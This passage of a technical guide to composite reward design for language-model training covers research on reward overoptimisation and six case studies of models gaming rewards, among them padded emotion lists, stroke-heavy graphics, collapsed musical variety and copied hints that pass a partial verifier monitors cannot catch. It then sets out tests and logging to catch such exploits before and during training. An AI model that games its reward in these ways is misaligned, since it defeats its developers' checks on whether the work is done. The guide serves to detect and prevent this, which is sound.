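| Proxy reward, χ² penalty | 16.94 |

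Using a penalty made a large difference, but the choice of penalty mattered little here, since the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The table shows each penalty at the best of several strengths, which nobody could have identified without a gold measure. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on the gold score because they found that enough optimisation could hack that too.

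### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of overoptimisation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against each one. The models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so the results are now historical, but later work still uses their method.

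The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here β is a constant fitted to the curve, unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

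Larger proxies had a smaller β, which postpones the decline, and more training data also helped. A larger policy started out better but overoptimised at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty made training stop at a smaller distance without improving the gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues' argument suggests that the form of the penalty could matter too.

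Each part of a composite reward may have its own turning point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes constrained training to counter overoptimisation. The normal model from the section on weights shows why the correlation between parts matters. Suppose two features have equal weights and correlation ρ, and ratings peak when each feature averages +2. If training moves both averages to m, the KL divergence is m²/(1 + ρ).

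| Correlation between the features | KL divergence at which both average +2 |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |

Diversity and semantic distance, which correlate at 0.6 in the story example, would therefore reach their turning points together and early. A limit on KL divergence that suits two independent features would be too loose for them. Testing each feature separately wouldn't reveal this, because a policy trained on diversity alone needs a KL divergence of 2 to reach +2, whatever ρ is.

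### A multiplied formula, tested during training

The most direct test of a hand-written formula is by Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. They trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on formulas made of simple measurements and checked whether a learned reward model's score rose along with the formula's. The basic version multiplies three features:

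- length, the number of words divided by 100;
- the unique-trigram ratio, which is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total;
- relevance, the similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer.

The researchers added the features one at a time. The final version keeps the three-part product only for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, the reward is the unique-trigram ratio times the similarity to a reference answer, rescaled to the same range as length. GPT-4 sorted the questions into these two types, and the researchers agreed with 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

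Training ran for up to 5,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, with a KL penalty. Every 500 steps, Kim and Seo scored answers to 805 test prompts with both the formula and the gold measure, a 34-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI judgements. No people rated the answers.

Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then lowered it while the proxy kept rising. Singhal and colleagues (2023) had found that rewarding length alone worked surprisingly well, but Kim and Seo point out that those runs lasted at most 400 steps, so they would have ended before the decline.

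The table gives the rank correlation between proxy and gold scores during training on two sets of prompts, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. The last three columns are for the models trained on AlpacaFarm.

| Reward | Rank correlation, Anthropic-HH | Rank correlation, AlpacaFarm | Win rate | Sentences on topic | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
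| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × unique trigrams | 0.05 | 0.63 | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × unique trigrams × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Different formula for each question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's comparisons of each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 also classified sentences as on or off topic. The last column measures word overlap with the correct answers on 119 tasks unlike those used in training.

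The added features made it harder for long but unhelpful responses to score well. The unique-trigram ratio discouraged repetition, and relevance discouraged straying off topic, though training on relevance alone did not raise the gold score. The correlations of 0.86 and above are less precise than they look, because each is based on about ten checkpoints from one run. They also measure only whether two scores rose together, so a gold score that rose a little and then levelled off could still give a high correlation. In longer runs with other models, the gold score stopped improving after about 5,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 for a 13-billion-parameter one, and then fluctuated.

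The last column shows the loss of a quality that the reward didn't measure. The three-part product raised the win rate from 23% to 41.5% but cut performance on the other tasks by about a third. When a prompt asked for three antonyms of a word, the model trained on the product listed many more. The formula rewarded this answer because it was longer, mostly free of repetition and on topic. Treating questions with definite answers separately prevented this loss but lowered the win rate by about four points. That method needs a reference answer, which a story doesn't have, so a story reward can use only the part with the correlation of 0.86.

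### Multiplying the features or adding them

Kim and Seo multiplied the features so that each would limit the effect of the others. Suppose one answer has 100 words, a unique-trigram ratio of 0.95 and a relevance of 0.8, and a padded answer has 300 words, a ratio of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.4. With length counted in hundreds of words, adding the features gives 2.75 for the first answer and 3.90 for the padded one. Multiplying them gives 0.76 and 0.60, so the better answer scores higher. An extra 100 words always adds one point to the sum, but it adds less to the product when the text is repetitive or off the subject.

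They trained a model with each version of the final formula.

| Combination | Win rate | Average length in tokens | Repeated four-word sequences | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied | 37.2% | 165 | 0.08 | 34.9 |
| Added | 36.2% | 199 | 0.11 | 31.4 |

The difference in win rate is small enough to be due to chance. The summed version produced longer and more repetitive answers, as expected from the argument, but only one run of each version is reported and the features were not on a common scale. The sum might have done better with standardised features and fitted weights.

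Multiplying the features weakens the incentive to pad an answer but doesn't remove it. If the padded answer above grew to 400 words at the same ratio and relevance, its product would be 0.80, which is higher than the good answer's. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so doubling the length always makes up for halving the relevance. A length gate would prevent this, because its value doesn't keep rising with the word count.

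### Agreement before training predicts only part of the result

Kim and Seo also tested how often each formula picked the better of two existing answers on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Length alone was right 52.2% of the time, and the three-part product only 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. Yet the product was a much better reward to train on. The mismatch is partly explained by RewardBench's safety and reasoning questions, which these formulas were not designed for. On its ordinary chat questions, the product was right 83.5% of the time and length alone 77.7%.

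Learned rewards show a milder version of the same mismatch. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold measure for the other nine. A reward model's accuracy correlated with the performance of the policy optimised against it at 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in performance after PPO training. Under PPO, comparisons between high-scoring and middling answers were the most informative. Training moves the policy towards high scores, so errors among poor answers soon stop mattering.

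Gao and colleagues varied the size and data of the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing and varied how the judge reaches its verdict. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold measure on a fixed set of human stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training against the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak quality.

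In one case, the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters. Under the reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. Under the judge that answered immediately, it peaked at 961. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes gave better rewards than the fully trained, more accurate ones. Larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the policy.

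Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Their gold measure was another model that answered immediately, which could favour similar judges, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The study does show that one reward can do better than another on existing stories but worse when used for training.

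A reward's similarity to a good reward is also a poor guide to how well it will work. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote reward formulas for a racing game, each a weighted sum of simple parts. The researchers measured how closely each formula's scores matched those of the expert-designed reward behind GT Sophy, a racing program that has beaten top human players. The correlation between this similarity and the resulting drivers' finishing places was −0.177. Because lower numbers mean better places, formulas closer to the expert's tended to do slightly better, but similarity explained only about 3% of the variation. Some drivers beat GT Sophy with formulas quite unlike its own.

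These drivers had completed only a fifth of the full training, so their placings are noisier. Another comparison in the study still supports the same conclusion. When the researchers adjusted the weights in each generated formula to match the best one, the scores became almost identical. The formulas contained much the same parts, and the differences in performance came largely from how the language model had weighted them. Checking formulas against preferences between recorded drives reliably predicted which formula would train the better driver only after about 100 preferences.

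### From learned rewards to formulas

Most of the evidence on overoptimisation concerns neural networks, and only some of it carries over to a formula. Laidlaw and colleagues' limit applies to any reward because it depends only on the correlation. The rise and fall of the gold score also carries over, since Kim and Seo saw it with a reward that only counted words. Gao and colleagues' constants do not carry over because they describe particular networks, and no one has fitted the same curves to a composite formula or to training with GRPO.

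More data helps a formula less than it helps a learned reward model. A reward model can learn new distinctions from additional comparisons, which is how more data improved the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In a formula with three features, more ratings can only refine the three weights. In the story example, even perfect weights reach a correlation of only 0.45 with ratings, and the reward misses the rest of what readers value. Omitted qualities are therefore a greater danger for a formula than for a network trained on whole stories.

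A network's score for unusual text is hard to predict, but a designer can calculate a formula's score for any combination of feature values before training and cap the score for combinations that look dangerous. In Kim and Seo's experiment, training on the final formula also harmed performance on other tasks less than training on learned rewards did. The formula gave a win rate of 37.2% and a score of 34.9 on the other tasks. A 13-billion-parameter reward model gave 34.1% and 28.8, while a 34-billion-parameter model gave a higher win rate, 44.0%, but halved performance on the other tasks, to 17.3.

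*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) provides some evidence that adding rules to a learned reward delays overoptimisation. Wang and Xiong used a language model to extract rules from explanations of why one answer was better than another. A second model checked each new answer against every rule, and they added the rescaled share of rules it satisfied to the learned reward. During two passes through the training data, the win rate of a policy trained on the learned reward alone began to fall after step 52, while the win rate of the policy trained with the rules stayed high. On a second set of prompts, the version with rules finished about five points ahead of all the others.

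Each measurement used only 128 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. An ordinary run with a lower learning rate and a KL penalty five times as strong also avoided the decline on the first set of prompts. This fits Gao and colleagues' view that such a penalty works like early stopping. The rules prevented the same decline without the stronger penalty.

Much of the benefit may have come from Wang and Xiong's instruction that the checking model count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. Without it, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 fell from 21.6% to 16.5%, about the same as the best version without rules. Because a language model judged each answer, their rules could also cover qualities that a formula of word counts leaves out, such as logical flow.

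## How models have gamed composite rewards

In five of the six cases below, the exploit emerged during optimisation; in the sixth, the digit task, researchers planted one to study how it spreads. Some of these rewards use learned models or human labels, but a hand-written formula can have the same weaknesses.

| Task | Weak part of the reward | Origin of the exploit | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
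| Designing molecules | A feature with no upper limit | Optimisation found it | Researchers looked at the top-scoring molecules |
| Naming emotions in videos | A score that rises with the number of words | Training found it | Human labels for the videos |
| Drawing vector graphics | One metric that can outweigh two others | Training found it | Ratings of other models' drawings |
| Writing piano music | No credit for variety | Training found it when run for longer | 14 listeners, who heard only the mildly trained model |
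| Replacing digits | A check on 2 digits out of 12 | Researchers planted it | Not needed, since code knows the right answer |
| Screening résumés | Penalties that were too harsh | Training found it | None, and the résumés were synthetic |

People rated drawings and music in two of these studies, but they never rated the outputs of the models that had learned the exploit.

### A feature with no upper limit

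Penalised logP is an old benchmark for programs that design molecules. LogP is the logarithm of how much of a compound dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, relative to water. *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) credits the formula to Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues:

score = logP − synthetic difficulty − ring penalty

Synthetic difficulty estimates how hard the molecule would be to make, and the ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms. The original version standardises each term using the training molecules, so an average one scores about 0. This is a weighted sum like the feature score in the story example, with weights of 1, −1 and −1 and no gates.

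The first term has no upper limit. Suppose that each carbon atom added to a straight chain raises logP by 0.5, and that logP has a standard deviation of 1.4 among the training molecules. Adding twenty carbons then raises the term by about 7 points. The penalties barely change, because a straight chain has no rings and a simple structure.

Published studies confirm that optimisers produced molecules with long chains, some of carbon and some of other elements. *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders* (2022) explains that maximising logP amounts to finding long hydrocarbon chains, and that the two penalties do not fix this. *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) reports "unrealistic" molecules with long sulfur chains, and notes that other optimisation methods had produced them too. In *TRACE* (2026), one search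 method scored only 1,000 molecules per run, yet its best molecules had long water-repelling chains and, in some runs, unusual phosphorus-rich groups. The score did not reflect these faults, and researchers found them by looking at the molecules.

*On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), by Renz and colleagues, describes failures that the usual performance metrics miss. It is weaker evidence about rule-based rewards because the failures occurred in generators guided by machine-learned predictors. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, which summarises the paper, reports similar symptoms, including long chains of atoms other than carbon and an optimiser that favoured heavy molecules with high logP.

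Published scores climbed far above the training average. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists best scores of 5.30 for JT-VAE, a 2018 generator, and 45.0 for MARS, from 2021, both without a length limit. Another generator, MolDQN, reached 11.8 with a length limit, but it used a version of the formula that does not standardise the terms. The ring penalty also varies: before standardising, a molecule with one 12-atom ring gets a penalty of 6 in versions that count the atoms beyond six, and 1 in a version that counts large rings. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which generator was better, even at maximising the formula.

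The usual fix was to cap molecule size. *Molecule Design by Latent Space Energy-Based Modeling and Gradual Distribution Shifting* (2023) reports results with and without a cap set at the length of the longest molecule in ZINC, a standard database. With a cap, the score can't rise forever, but it still rewards growth up to the limit. *TRACE* capped molecules at 60 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and both search methods it compared still exploited molecule size.

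Rewarding logP within a target range would deal with the cause. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) called the objective mis-specified because chemists want logP in a range suitable for drugs, not as high as possible. The paper still used penalised logP so that its results could be compared with earlier ones. Later work has moved towards several objectives at once. *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization* added a task that combines logP with a measure of drug-likeness, and *TRACE* bases its headline score on six objectives and keeps penalised logP as a separate diagnostic.

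### A score that rises with every extra word

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video without a fixed list of choices. The main reward compares the model's words with labels people gave the video. It treats synonyms as one answer using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions.

Extra synonyms therefore don't lower the score, and each new emotion is another chance to match a label. The researchers noticed that the trained model wrote long lists of redundant emotion words. Kim and Seo saw a similar effect when they rewarded length directly, but here length was only a side effect of how the metric counted matches.

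Lian and colleagues tried three fixes. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 if the model lists more words than there are labels. In the table, n is the number of words and m is the number of labels. The middle columns show each factor applied to a video with three labels. The test score uses the reward's matching metric without the penalty.

| Factor when n exceeds m | 6 words | 12 words | Test score |
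|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.44 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists. The strictest also caused what the researchers call reward degradation, so they recommend the other two. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports a different score for the strictest factor, 67.60, but the same scores otherwise.

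The penalty therefore appears to lower the score by at most one point, compared with a gain of about six points over the earlier model, which scored 62.52. Even this may overstate the loss, because the test metric has the same loophole as the reward. The model without a penalty may have its small lead because it produces long lists. Checking this would require human ratings or a metric that penalizes wrong guesses.

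Lian and colleagues describe the logarithmic factor as the loosest, but it acts as a hard gate when a video has only one label. In that case log m is 0, so any list of two or more words scores zero.

All three factors depend on knowing how many labels are correct. A story has no correct number of sensory details or named characters, so a designer who counts them has to choose a maximum, preferably based on the reference set.

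Adding more rewards was not a good defence either. In a version of the model that wrote out its reasoning first, the matching reward alone gave a test score of 63.35, and adding a reward for correct format raised it to 66.49. Adding three more rewards lowered it to 59.53, worse than the earlier model without reinforcement learning. These three rewarded consistency between the reasoning and the answer, naming the right emotions in the reasoning, and agreement with the video. Lian and colleagues blame interference between the rewards, although the reward for agreement with the video also lowered the score when used alone.

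### One metric that outweighs the others

Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RULER*, studied models that write code for vector graphics, which are drawings made of shapes and lines. One of their experiments used GRPO with a weighted sum of three learned metrics:

- CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its description;
- an aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive the picture is;
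- the Human Preference Score (HPS), which predicts which pictures people prefer.

These looked like good components. On 900 drawings that people had rated, the ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the aesthetic score and 0.55 with CLIP. These correlations are about twice the highest that Tutone and colleagues found for any measure of stories.

The table compares the model before and after training on the sum. For the rubric score, a separate AI model, GPT-5-mini, rated each drawing against a list of criteria. Length is in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model writes.

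| Measure | Illustrations, before | Illustrations, after | Icons, before | Icons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.244 | 0.196 | 0.266 | 0.232 |
| Aesthetic score | 4.31 | 6.70 | 4.42 | 6.21 |
| HPS | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.234 | 0.239 |
| Rubric score | 0.432 | 0.464 | 0.395 | 0.262 |
| Length | 400 | 700 | 300 | 6,300 |

The model learned to cover icons with dense, overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. This raised the aesthetic score but made the icons match the description less well. The code also grew to about 20 times its previous length, which was an obvious warning sign.

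CLIP was supposed to guard against pictures that ignore the prompt, but its scale was too small to do so without a very large weight. On illustrations, the aesthetic score rose by 2.39 while CLIP fell by 0.048. CLIP would have needed about 50 times the weight of the aesthetic score for its fall to cancel that gain, and the ratio is about the same for icons. Standardising the metrics would have made the trade-off visible before training, but it would not have capped the aesthetic score.

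The damage was uneven, and the rubric score for illustrations rose slightly. A designer who tested only illustrations might have concluded that training had worked. The rubric score is also an indirect measure. It correlated with human ratings at 0.79 on the 900 drawings, but none of those came from a model trained on the three metrics, and nobody rated that model's drawings.

Ran and colleagues replaced the sum with a rubric of six criteria written for each prompt. A vision-language model, which processes both text and images, scored every drawing on each criterion. The rubric score rose to 0.693 for illustrations and 0.683 for icons. In a blind comparison on 150 prompts, people preferred the trained model's drawing 122 times and the untrained model's 14 times, with 14 ties. Writing the rubrics for 30,737 prompts cost about $2,000. Training probably cost more, because the vision-language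 model has to score every drawing.

In one variant of the fix, Ran and colleagues used stricter criteria that focused on structure. The model began writing words from the prompt inside the picture, such as the object's name, even though the reward subtracted points for this. The rubric score for illustrations was only 0.536.

The penalty may have been too small. It had a weight of 2, while most criteria in the main rubric have a weight of 5. If the variant used similar weights, a label that raised a single criterion by more than 0.4 on its scale of 0 to 1 would have added more reward than the penalty removed. Gains elsewhere can outweigh any additive penalty in this way, and the exploit occurred even though the reward explicitly penalized it.

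### A reward that scores each piece alone

A reward can also fail when each output looks acceptable on its own. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that writes short piano pieces as MIDI files, which list the notes to play. Software turned each piece into sound, and a learned model from Meta predicted how much people would enjoy a ten-second excerpt. That prediction was the whole reward rather than part of a composite, but it scored outputs one at a time, as composite rewards usually do.

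After 200 training steps with a KL penalty, the pieces had more notes, fewer silent beats and a wider range of loudness. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department each rated excerpts from both models on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had produced each excerpt. The trained model's excerpts scored 1.22 points higher on average. The sample is small, but the ratings are direct evidence that moderate optimisation improved the music.

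Jonason and colleagues then trained for 1,000 steps, once with the same KL penalty and once without any. The predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. The researchers averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces from each model. Varied pieces blur together in such an average, but the averages for the heavily trained models showed distinct patterns because their pieces often had the same notes at the same moments.

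The reward scored each piece separately, so it did not penalize the loss of variety. Writing the same 8-point piece 1,000 times earns the same average as writing 1,000 different 8-point pieces. GRPO also compares outputs only by their rewards, so it does nothing to preserve a second good piece that scores slightly lower than the first.

A KL penalty should preserve some variety, but the one in this experiment was weak. Suppose the starting model writes two pieces equally often, and their rewards differ by half a point. By the formula in the section on weights, with β = 0.04, the higher-reward piece is about 270,000 times as likely as the other at the optimum (exp(0.5/0.04)), though GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure. A penalty this weak would slow the collapse more than prevent it, which is consistent with the longer run, where variety fell even though the penalty was kept.

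The listening test did not include the heavily trained models, so it can't show whether their individual pieces had also become worse. Ratings of single excerpts would not necessarily reveal the repetition either, since a listener may enjoy a piece without knowing that the next one is nearly identical. The predicted ratings can't replace a listening test, because even the mildly trained model's pieces often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists. Jonason and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the rating model.

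The remedy was to train less, which means somewhat lower predicted enjoyment. Jonason and colleagues did not measure how much variety was lost for each extra point of reward, so a designer can't use their results to decide when to stop training.

### A check that covers only part of the answer

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) deliberately built an exploit into the reward in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which code checks each answer. Their prompts gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. The model had to apply the rule to six digits and write out the 12-digit result. The reward was 1 if the last two digits were right and 0 otherwise.

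Each prompt also contained a misleading hint, which ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a small language model on examples of which about 30% were correct solutions, 30% copied the hint, and 40% were wrong answers that the check rejects. The model had therefore already learned to copy the hint when GRPO began. The table gives the results after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

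| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Copied hints displaced correct answers even though both earned the same reward, partly because copying was more common at the start. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score for each kind of answer, an update changes each score in proportion to the probability of that kind of answer, multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. That difference is 0.305 for both kinds, so the increases are proportional to 0.391 × 0.305 = 0.12 for accepted errors and 0.305 × 0.305 = 0.09 for correct answers, and the gap between them widens.

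That alone does not explain the collapse, because correct answers would still become more common at first in the simplified policy, as training also takes probability away from rejected answers. In a real network, the different kinds of answer share parameters, so a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can also make copied hints more likely than correct answers. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. Copying a line is probably also easier to learn than making six replacements.

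In a simpler simulated task, whether correctness rose or fell during training depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the digit task, the share started at 56%.

The reward curve looked excellent throughout. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from the training record alone that copied answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were correct. The experimenters could see the problem only because they had the full answers. The equivalent check when training a model to write stories is to have someone read the stories.

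The fix uses audits to check whether accepted answers are really correct. The algorithm estimates which change to the model would make the known errors more common, removes the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and moves the model the other way. Auditing every accepted answer took about 293 labels per run, out of 320 outputs. Auditing a quarter of them took 72 labels and lowered correctness by only two percentage points. A simpler correction, without the adjustment for the acceptance rate, ended at 98.4% correctness with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter. The adjustment made the model improve sooner but did not improve its final correctness.

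These labels were exact because code produced them. For stories, an audit would depend on readers' opinions, which may differ. The experiment also provides little evidence of how easily training finds an exploit that nobody has demonstrated. Moya and colleagues cite work by Helff and colleagues (2026) in which training did find one. Models were asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but they passed the check by listing each example's label instead.

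### A penalty that makes rejection the safe choice

Closing a loophole with a large penalty can create another. Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a small language model to read a résumé and a job description, give the candidate a score, and select or reject them. The reward was

0.4 × decision + 0.2 × score accuracy + 0.2 × skills + 0.2 × experience

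The decision part gives +2 for selecting a suitable candidate, 0 for rejecting an unsuitable one, −1 for selecting an unsuitable one and −2 for rejecting a suitable one. The other three parts run from −1 to +1 and measure, for example, whether the model's score and decision fit the candidate's experience.

These are the final values. Jain and colleagues report that harsher penalties in early runs made training unstable and the model pessimistic. They don't give the earlier penalty values or any results from those runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

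A calculation shows how it could happen. Let p be the probability that a candidate is suitable and F the penalty for selecting an unsuitable one. If the decision doesn't affect the other parts of the reward, selecting earns 2p − F(1 − p) on average and rejecting earns −2p. Selecting then pays only if

p > F / (F + 4)

With the final penalty of 1, the model should select anyone with more than a 20% chance of being suitable. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 50%. With a penalty of 10, it is 71%, so the model gets more reward by rejecting a candidate who is 70% likely to be suitable. The designer wanted fewer unsuitable selections, and a policy can achieve that by rejecting nearly everyone whose suitability is in any doubt.

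Jain and colleagues adjusted the penalties by trial and error. They also tuned the training settings, using a low learning rate, a KL penalty and a single pass through the data, so we can't credit the improvement to the penalties alone.

On 104 test résumés, accuracy rose from 89.4% before reinforcement learning to 91.4% after it, a difference of two résumés. The earlier model selected two unsuitable candidates and the final model selected none. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that both models rejected 9 of the 61 suitable candidates, so training did not reduce the mistake that the reward penalised most heavily.

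The final average reward was also low, at −0.03, when a correct rejection with full marks on the other three parts earns 0.6 and a correct selection earns 1.4. Templates and rules generated the résumés and job descriptions, and no recruiter judged the results. The study therefore can't show whether the final model would treat real candidates more fairly than the pessimistic one.

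## Testing the reward before training and repairing it afterwards

Scoring a few hundred texts with a formula takes seconds, while a training run can take days, so the cheapest tests should come first:

1. Score deliberately damaged texts.
2. Find the text that maximises each feature alone.
3. Pick the best of n outputs for larger and larger n, and have people rate the winners.
4. Run a short training job.

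After fixing a failure, the designer should rerun the earlier tests, because a fix can open a new loophole.

### Scoring damaged texts

The designer takes about 50 decent outputs and damages each one in several ways. The table shows this for the ordinary story from the section on scaling, using correlation weights and invented measurements. Every version keeps its opening line and stays within 120 words, so the gates have no effect.

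| Version | Vocabulary diversity | Semantic distance | Concreteness | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 words | 0.78 | 0.68 | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0.78 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| Padded with a list of 20 new words | 0.82 | 0.70 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Padded by repeating the last 20 words | 0.65 | 0.60 | 2.75 | −0.50 |

The formula penalises the repetition but gives the shuffled story and the word list higher scores than the original. Shuffling could affect only semantic distance, and it may barely change the embeddings used to calculate that measure.

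To test for copying, the designer can take the highest-scoring of the 400 human stories, replace its first sentence with the required opening line, and submit it for every prompt. If scores are normally distributed, that story will typically score about 2.0, three standard deviations above the mean. The formula does not compare a story with its prompt or with other stories, so a policy could earn that score on every prompt by memorising one story. A gate on long word sequences shared with the reference set would catch the copying, and a check on variety across prompts would catch the repetition.

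Nearly every original should score higher than its damaged version. If the formula's scores were unrelated to the damage, the original would still score higher in about 25 of 50 pairs, and any count from 18 to 32 would be consistent with chance.

### Maximising each feature alone

A simple program can search for texts that score extremely high on one feature at a time. It replaces a random word, keeps the change if the feature rises, and repeats this thousands of times. In the story example, suppose the searches reach 1.0 for diversity, 1.0 for semantic distance and 5.0 for concreteness. If the other two features stay average in each text, the three texts score 1.80, 2.00 and 1.60, and each beats more than 99% of the human stories. Clipping the z-scores at +2 lowers the scores to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40, which are still above average. The designer should read these texts. If a text is nonsense,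 its feature needs either a formula that lowers the reward at very high values or a separate check.

A language model can search for subtler exploits. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to attack the rubrics another model uses to grade answers. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and a separate judge must confirm the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if it lowers the bad answer's score and keeps the other valid criteria.

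On nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. A language model checked all the criteria, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a formula. But the rule for accepting a revision is easy to apply to one. The designer can keep one file of known exploits and another of good outputs, and rescore both after every change.

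### Having people rate the best of n

Raising n in best-of-n selection shows what the formula favours among outputs the model already writes. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and linearly related to quality, with a correlation of 0.44 among the model's own stories. The last column shows how often a reader with noise-free ratings would prefer the highest-scoring story to a random one for the same prompt.

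| n | KL divergence | Rise in score, in standard deviations | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 72% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 78% |

Real readers disagree, so their win rates will be closer to 50%. A win rate that falls as n grows suggests that the score has stopped tracking quality. Detecting the fall takes a large sample. With 100 comparisons at each n, a drop from 65% to 55% is only about 1.5 standard errors, and with 400 it is nearly 3.

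### Running a short training job

Training can produce outputs that the starting model almost never writes, so a reward that passes the first three tests still needs a trial training run. People should rate the results of this run too, because two models with the same reward score can differ greatly in quality.

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw pictures containing requested words, with a reward based on how accurately text-recognition software read them. One training method, Flow-GRPO, raised the reward from 0.58 to 0.87 and then to 0.95, partly by making the lettering so large that it crowded out the rest of the picture. Their own method also reached 0.87. They then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images, one from each model, and asked them to pick winners.

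| Model | Text-recognition reward | Picked for overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 33.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained for longer | 0.95 | 8.1% |

On text accuracy, 83% of the votes were for a tie among the trained models, so people saw little benefit from the higher reward. Wang and colleagues also corrected the reward by combining it with a learned model's ratings of image quality. The corrected score fell from 0.55 to 0.48 as Flow-GRPO's reward rose from 0.87 to 0.95. They chose the correction after studying hacked images, so the corrected score is weaker evidence than the votes.

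A short training run can't rule out failures that appear later. In the main medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold measure rose until about step 240 and then fell, so a 100-step trial would have shown only improvement.

### What to log, and when to stop

The full run therefore needs monitoring throughout. The thresholds below are examples for the invented 100-word stories.

| Measurement | Stop and investigate if |
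|---|---|
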